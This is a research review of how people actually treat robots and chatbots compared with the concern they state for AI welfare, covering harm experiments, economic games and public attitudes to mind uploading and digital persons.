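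Part of people's reluctance to harm robots may be involuntary. Horstmann and colleagues describe a study in which watching someone torture Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, increased viewers' physiological arousal. In a brain-imaging study, watching the mistreatment of Pleo and of a human produced similar patterns of activity in regions linked to emotion. People can react this way without believing that the robot suffers. At a workshop in Geneva, Kate Darling had people name and play with Pleo robots, then asked them to torture and kill the robots. Most hesitated, but the workshop was not a controlled experiment and Darling could draw no firm conclusions from it, according to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015).

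### Giving up money to spare an AI

*Reluctance to Harm AI* tested whether people would give up a small payment to avoid harming an AI. Its 394 participants, recruited through Prolific, played three rounds of a game with ChatGPT-4, and in each round they could "harm" it for the payment or refrain. It described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and thanked them if they refrained. On average, they harmed it in 60% of the rounds.

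*Moral Concern for AI* reports a similar game with GPT-4o and 498 Americans, who chose harm in an average of 1.4 rounds, or 47% of the time. The two experiments used different models and samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have become kinder. In both experiments, most participants doubted that AIs can suffer, yet many still gave up money to avoid harming one.

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) reports that people who refused to harm an AI for money gave reasons such as that harming it was wrong or would show bad character. Neither reason requires the AI to feel anything. Participants may also have disliked reading long descriptions of pain and given up a little money to avoid them. An experiment could separate these explanations by never showing participants the AI's reply. People who refrain on principle should still refrain, while those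 avoiding unpleasant text should take the money.

In the second experiment, women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI. This fits poorly with the AIMS survey results, in which older people were less supportive of protecting AIs and saw less of a mind in them, and sex made little difference to moral concern. The Americans who express the most sympathy for AI may therefore not be the ones who treat it best. The mismatch may have little to do with AI. Willingness to harm also rose with selfishness and psychopathy, and women and older people may be less inclined to hurt anyone for a small bonus.

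The bonuses in both games were small, and the experiments don't show whether someone who gives up a few cents to spare a chatbot would also give up fifty dollars. Charitable giving is another possible measure. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 50% of people who had watched a video saying that robots could have minds chose a pro-robot organisation to receive a donation, against 40% of the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant.

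### Games with cooperative machines

Economic games test whether people will give up money to treat a partner fairly. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them. They cooperated less only when it served their selfish interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI. The findings come from nine experiments with four well-known games and one new one, according to the NOMIS Foundation, which supports scientific research.

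The clearest case is the Trust game, in which most American second players exploited an AI that had already cooperated with them, while Japanese players treated AI and human partners more alike. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the 2021 study's senior author, says people will exploit a robot if they realise it will cooperate no matter what. She worries that self-driving cars could get stuck if nobody lets them join traffic.

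This behaviour conflicts with what people say makes an AI worth sparing. In Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment, strong cooperation with humans was among the features that most increased how wrong it seemed to harm an AI. In the Trust game, an AI's cooperation gave people the chance to exploit it. The two results can be reconciled, since taking points from a program is very different from harming it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not believe exploitation can hurt machines. People may also not think a machine has to weigh its own interests against shared ones before it cooperates, they suggest, and so may see no sacrifice to repay.

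Results from games with language models are more mixed. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made payoff-lowering decisions more often with AI than with humans in all five of its games. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), cooperation rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma did not differ significantly, at 52% with humans and 49% with AI. But among players who refused to cooperate, those playing with an AI were more likely to be exploiting their partner, meaning that they expected it to cooperate.

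Other experiments suggest that people can cooperate with AI partners as much as with human ones. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair-minded language models about as much as with one another, but not with selfish or altruistic models. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2. A single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and once people could communicate, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. The messages didn't need to be friendly or emotional.

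That result is weak evidence of moral concern. In a repeated game, a partner can punish selfishness in later rounds, so even a player who cares nothing for the AI has good reason to cooperate. Altruistic agents won less cooperation than fair ones, which fits this explanation, because players can exploit a generous partner that won't retaliate.

People can also treat machines less harshly than they treat other people. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), an auction experiment with 1,395 people in the United Kingdom, found that participants held back against a rival labelled as an optimising machine. They may have thought they couldn't beat it or felt no urge to outdo it, and neither reason would show concern for the machine. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants hardly reacted emotionally when AI agents described as following fixed rules betrayed them, because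 they blamed the programmers' code. People who don't take such betrayals personally may also think little of betraying a machine.

### Public places and chatbots

People in a laboratory know that researchers are watching. Horstmann and colleagues describe a field trial in which Matthias Rehm and Anders Krogsager put a Nao robot in a semi-public place and watched how people treated it. Some were rude to it, and others were curious, polite or concerned. Other studies of robots and virtual characters in public settings have found similar abuse. No experimenter ordered these people to be unkind, so their rudeness is better evidence of their attitudes than obedience in a laboratory. But insulting a robot carries no penalty, and people may do it to test the robot or amuse friends, so it is hard to say how much of the rudeness was meant as cruelty.

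Behaviour towards chatbots is just as hard to interpret. Someone may thank a chatbot out of habit or swear at it because it got an answer wrong. Prindle Institute (2025) distinguishes two reasons for not being mean to chatbots: people should avoid acting cruelly even towards objects, and the chatbot itself might be harmed. Counting polite and abusive messages can't reveal which reason, if either, a user accepts. A more informative test would be whether users change their behaviour after learning that the developer thinks the chatbot might be able to suffer.

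### Petitions and demonstrations

Stated concern should matter most for policy when it leads to political action. In Patric Spence's petition experiment, which Anthis and colleagues describe, 46% of the 167 students said they would sign for robot rights, with a margin of error of about eight points. The students only said they would sign, which takes even less effort than the few seconds needed to sign a petition.

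In the 2023 AIMS survey, 35.6% of people with an opinion said they would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. If 18% of the sample had no opinion, as was typical for such statements in 2021, that is about 29% of all adults, or more than 70 million Americans. Far fewer have demonstrated for AI. The comparison is only partly fair, because most respondents don't believe that any current AI is sentient, and people don't usually protest a wrong they think hasn't happened. Respondents also said only that they would consider joining, which is not a commitment to do so.

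This explanation is less convincing for the AIMS question that omits the word "sentient", where 29.3% said they would consider demonstrating against the mistreatment of AIs in general, which already exist. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that virtually nobody, and not a single political party or ethics committee, is standing up for conscious AI. Caviola suggests that the link between concern and action may stay weak even if beliefs change. People who come to think that AIs are sentient might befriend them but not consider the issue important when they vote. Politicians have little reason to act on views that don't decide votes.

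### What the experiments imply about sentient AI

Nearly all of these experiments used machines that participants had little reason to think could feel. Smashing a crawling toy or taking 100 points from a program in an online game is consistent with believing that sentient AI deserves respect and supporting welfare standards for AIs that suffer. So for most of the harm and exploitation, there may be no gap between what people say and what they do. There is stronger evidence of a gap when it comes to torture. In AIMS, 60.7% of people with an opinion agreed with a statement that torturing AIs is wrong, which didn't mention sentience, yet all of Bartneck's participants kept shocking a robot that said it was in pain. However, those participants knew they were in an experiment and may have assumed that no real torture was taking place.

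Believing that an AI has feelings might make people treat it better, but it wouldn't guarantee good treatment. In Milgram's experiment and the Trust game, some participants mistreated people they knew could feel. Under the same pressures, people probably wouldn't treat a sentient AI any better. Outside the laboratory, laws and concern for reputation discourage people from exploiting one another, but an AI would have neither protection unless people created it. This is a reason to adopt welfare rules regardless of how much sympathy the public reports.

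People's reluctance to harm machines is more likely to carry over to sentient AI than the harm they did, but it may protect the wrong systems. People held back when a machine pleaded, objected or thanked them, whether or not they thought it could feel. If they keep responding to the same cues, they could spare a chatbot that pleads without suffering and overlook a sentient system that sorts data in the background and never addresses a human. Caviola raises a similar possibility, that people may believe AIs they talk to are sentient but not equally advanced ones working out of sight.

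A better test would ask people what protections AI should have, then offer them money weeks later to harm an AI. The researchers would randomly vary the size of the payment, whether the AI pleads, and what participants learn about its capacity to feel. If stated concern guides behaviour, supporters of protection should turn down larger payments than opponents, and the difference should be widest when participants believe the AI can suffer. But researchers can't truthfully tell participants that a current AI feels pain, and if an AI ever did, it would be wrong to run the experiment.

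## Attitudes toward mind uploading and digital persons

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, which would create a digital person. Most Americans with an opinion on it seem to oppose it, even though respondents to the AIMS survey showed more concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for any of the ten other kinds of AI they rated.

Unlike other AIs, a digital person has a human past. Attitudes toward digital persons are revealing because origin, identity and feeling usually go together in humans, but an upload could have some of these without the others. Someone might believe that an upload can suffer but regard it as a stranger with a dead person's memories. Someone else might think it feels nothing and still object to deleting it, as they would object to burning a dead friend's diaries.

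As with sentient AI, whether to create a digital person is a separate question from how to treat one afterwards. Nearly all the evidence on uploading is about whether to create one.

### The scientist who uploaded himself

The most detailed research comes from a team at the University of Helsinki. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people. Participants read a short story, adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time while a computer copies how each cell works. Once the computer has copied them all, the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

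Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They had no firm hypotheses about uploading and tested many possible predictors, including personality, values, religiosity and skill at reading emotions in people's eyes.

Three traits stood out: purity (the moral importance people give to decency, chastity and avoiding degradation), sexual disgust (how disgusting they find things like overhearing strangers having sex) and interest in science fiction. The table shows how many points approval changed with each extra point on a trait, holding the other predictors constant. A dash means the trait was not in the model.

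| Sample | People | Purity | Sexual disgust | Science fiction | Variation explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Mechanical Turk | 268 | −0.25 | – | +0.10 | 20% |
| Visitors to a Finnish library | 160 | −0.27 | – | +0.24 | 31% |
| Visitors to the same library, second study | 221 | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32% |
| Finnish students, online | 303 | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9% |

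The purity and science fiction results are fairly convincing because they appeared in all four samples and in two countries. They are modest in size. Two people who differ by two points on purity, a large difference on a seven-point scale, would differ by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points in approval. Even the best model left two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and in the second library study age and gender alone accounted for 12%. (The student figure may be less reliable, because the researchers give identical fit statistics for two different models.)

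These results show who approves more than others, but not how many people approve or whether reading science fiction makes them more approving.

Participants rated how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were at an average of between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7, so the results do not show that the public finds uploading disgusting. General worries about germs and infection did not predict disapproval. Sensitivity to sexual disgust did, and nobody has explained why. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who score high on it may object to treating the mind as a thing. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), however, Laakasuo said that his team had repeated the result "over and over again" and could not make sense of it.

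The researchers calculate that, with twelve unrelated predictors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$$

They use this to dismiss several results that didn't recur, including a link between disapproval and caring about harm. That may be too quick, because the link appeared in both library studies, and two false positives in the same direction are much less likely than one. The link was absent among the Americans and not significant among the students, but those groups differed from the library visitors in other ways.

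### Do people think the scientist survives?

Laakasuo and colleagues also randomly assigned readers to different versions of the story. In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, he swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, and the versions differed in whether his heart kept beating and whether readers learned how he felt afterwards. None of these changes significantly affected approval, and the researchers conclude that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up.

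The samples were too small to support so firm a conclusion. With about 40 readers for each destination, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if it was at least

$$(1.96+0.84)\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{40}}\approx 0.63$$

standard deviations. That is larger than the gap between Japan and the United States in attitudes to mistreating robots. A moderate preference for an android over a chimpanzee could easily have gone unnoticed.

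The researchers also conclude that people see uploading as a way to extend life, not as a form of death. As evidence, they report that people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, but the effect was small and no longer significant once the model included sexual disgust. They also report a link between condemning suicide and approving of uploading, but this may be backwards. The paper describes higher scores on its suicide scale as greater acceptance of suicide, and all four statements on the scale favour allowing it. If the description is right, people who accept suicide were more accepting of uploading. That would fit a general belief that people may do as they like with their own bodies, and would be little evidence that people think the scientist survives.

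Either way, these measures are indirect, and researchers could ask people about the belief directly. The story can't test it because readers learn that the scientist "wakes up" in the computer, which already implies that he survived.

### Machiavellian personalities

Some AI safety researchers worry that uploading would appeal to callous people, who might use a digital mind's extra abilities to gain power over others. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for signs of this among 1,007 English speakers recruited through Prolific. Participants completed questionnaires on disgust and on the "dark" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a manipulative and calculating outlook). They also judged twelve dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, then read the uploading story and rated the scientist's decision.

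The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with approval. The last column squares the correlation to give the share of variation in approval that the trait accounts for by itself.

| Trait | Correlation with approval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |
| Accepting harm to one person for the sake of others | +0.26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | +0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | +0.15 | 2% |
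| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 | less than 1% |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | 0% |

Machiavellianism made the headlines, but it is a weak predictor. If both traits follow bell curves, the chance that the more Machiavellian of two randomly chosen people is also the more approving is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.18)}{\pi}\approx 0.56$$

The researchers predicted that psychopathy would matter. It had a weak effect in their preregistered model, but the effect disappeared when they removed a nonsignificant link. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, and the new model fitted better. They call this analysis exploratory in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they attribute the result to a preregistered model. Only Machiavellianism still predicted approval in a model with all three dark traits, which gives the finding some support, but it needs to be tested in a new sample.

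The concern about callous uploaders also depends on whether callous people want to upload themselves, not only on whether they approve of uploading. Only one of the nine statements, on how "appealing" the decision was, comes close to measuring whether respondents would want to upload themselves. People can think that someone else had every right to upload his mind without wanting to do the same.

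The scientist in the story, Henry Willington, experiments on himself because the permits for human research would take too long. Some readers who said he should be punished may also have been objecting to the missing permits. Machiavellian readers may care less about such rules, which could produce the correlation even if they had no special interest in digital immortality. Giving half the readers a version in which Henry has his permits would show how much this matters.

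Religious belief may also reduce approval of mind uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people were least likely to approve if they believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered. The sample again had 1,007 people, so these may be the same respondents and not an independent check on the earlier results.

### What Americans say about uploading in general

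The 2023 AIMS supplement included two questions about mind uploading that did not depend on a story. In one, respondents placed themselves on a scale between supporting and opposing uploading. They read that supporters think uploaded humans could use fewer resources, live longer without disease and become more intelligent, while opponents think uploading would mean "we are no longer truly human" and would distract people from improving the real world. The other question asked whether respondents supported humans using advanced technology to upload their minds in the future. Pauketat and colleagues got the idea for the questions from a Twitter post.

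*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the public as generally opposed and puts opposition at 59%, with a margin of error of about three points. If that figure comes from the agree–disagree question, it probably excludes people with no opinion, as other AIMS figures do. With 15% undecided, opponents would then be about half of all adults.

The same respondents were even warier of changing living people, with 71% supporting a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. A ban is a stronger demand than opposition, so it should attract fewer people. Acquiescence may explain some of the gap, because people who tend to agree with any statement would support both the ban and uploading.

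The supplement's focus on risk may have increased opposition. Neither question covered whether an uploaded person would be the same person or would feel anything, so respondents could have opposed uploading because they thought it would kill people or let rich people live forever, or because it sounded unpleasant.

### How people would treat a digital person

There is much less evidence on how people think digital persons should be treated. All nine statements in the 2021 uploading study are about the scientist or his decision, and the AIMS uploading questions are about whether humans should upload their minds. None of these items covers whether it is acceptable to switch off a person who has been uploaded.

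The AIMS ratings of moral concern for digital brain copies are the closest evidence, but general concern is very different from support for any particular right.

In principle, AIMS also covers the rights of uploads, because its definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains. People who favoured legal rights for sentient AIs were therefore also endorsing rights for sentient uploads, though few are likely to have pictured one. Support might be higher if the question named a person who had been uploaded, or lower if respondents thought of the upload as an unnatural copy.

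Attitudes toward uploading and toward digital persons may still be connected. In the Helsinki studies, science fiction fans approved more of uploading. In the AIMS supplement by Pauketat and colleagues, self-identified fans were more concerned about how AIs are treated and more supportive of a bill of rights for sentient AIs. Older people tended to be less sympathetic on both subjects. So the people most willing to allow uploading may also be the most willing to protect uploaded minds. This is an inference from separate groups of respondents, and the average American seems to oppose uploading but have some concern for the uploaded person.

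Views on identity would matter most for rights that depend on a person's history. If Henry owned a house, someone who thinks he survived the transfer would let him keep it. Someone who thinks the upload is a new conscious being might want the law to protect it from harm but let Henry's heirs inherit the house. Someone who thinks the upload is only a program might let the computer's owner delete it. A single question about "rights for uploads" would not distinguish these three views.

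Existing research on AI rights is a poor guide to attitudes toward uploaded people. Lima and colleagues' respondents firmly opposed letting AIs hold assets, but those AIs had never owned anything. Taking property from someone who owned it before being uploaded may seem quite different from refusing to give it to a chatbot.

Copying makes identity even harder to judge. Laakasuo and colleagues chose a story in which the original brain is destroyed so that readers would not have to consider two Henrys at once. If the scientist had survived and met his upload, readers might have been much less inclined to treat it as Henry, even though the program would be the same. Two uploads of Henry could not each be the sole owner of his house, but both could have the same claim not to suffer.

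A chatbot trained on a dead woman's messages imitates how she wrote but does not copy her brain. People might object to it because she never consented or because it could upset her family. They might also want it treated respectfully for her sake, without thinking that it is her or that it feels anything. Their views on Henry's upload are therefore weak evidence of what they would accept for a chatbot like this.
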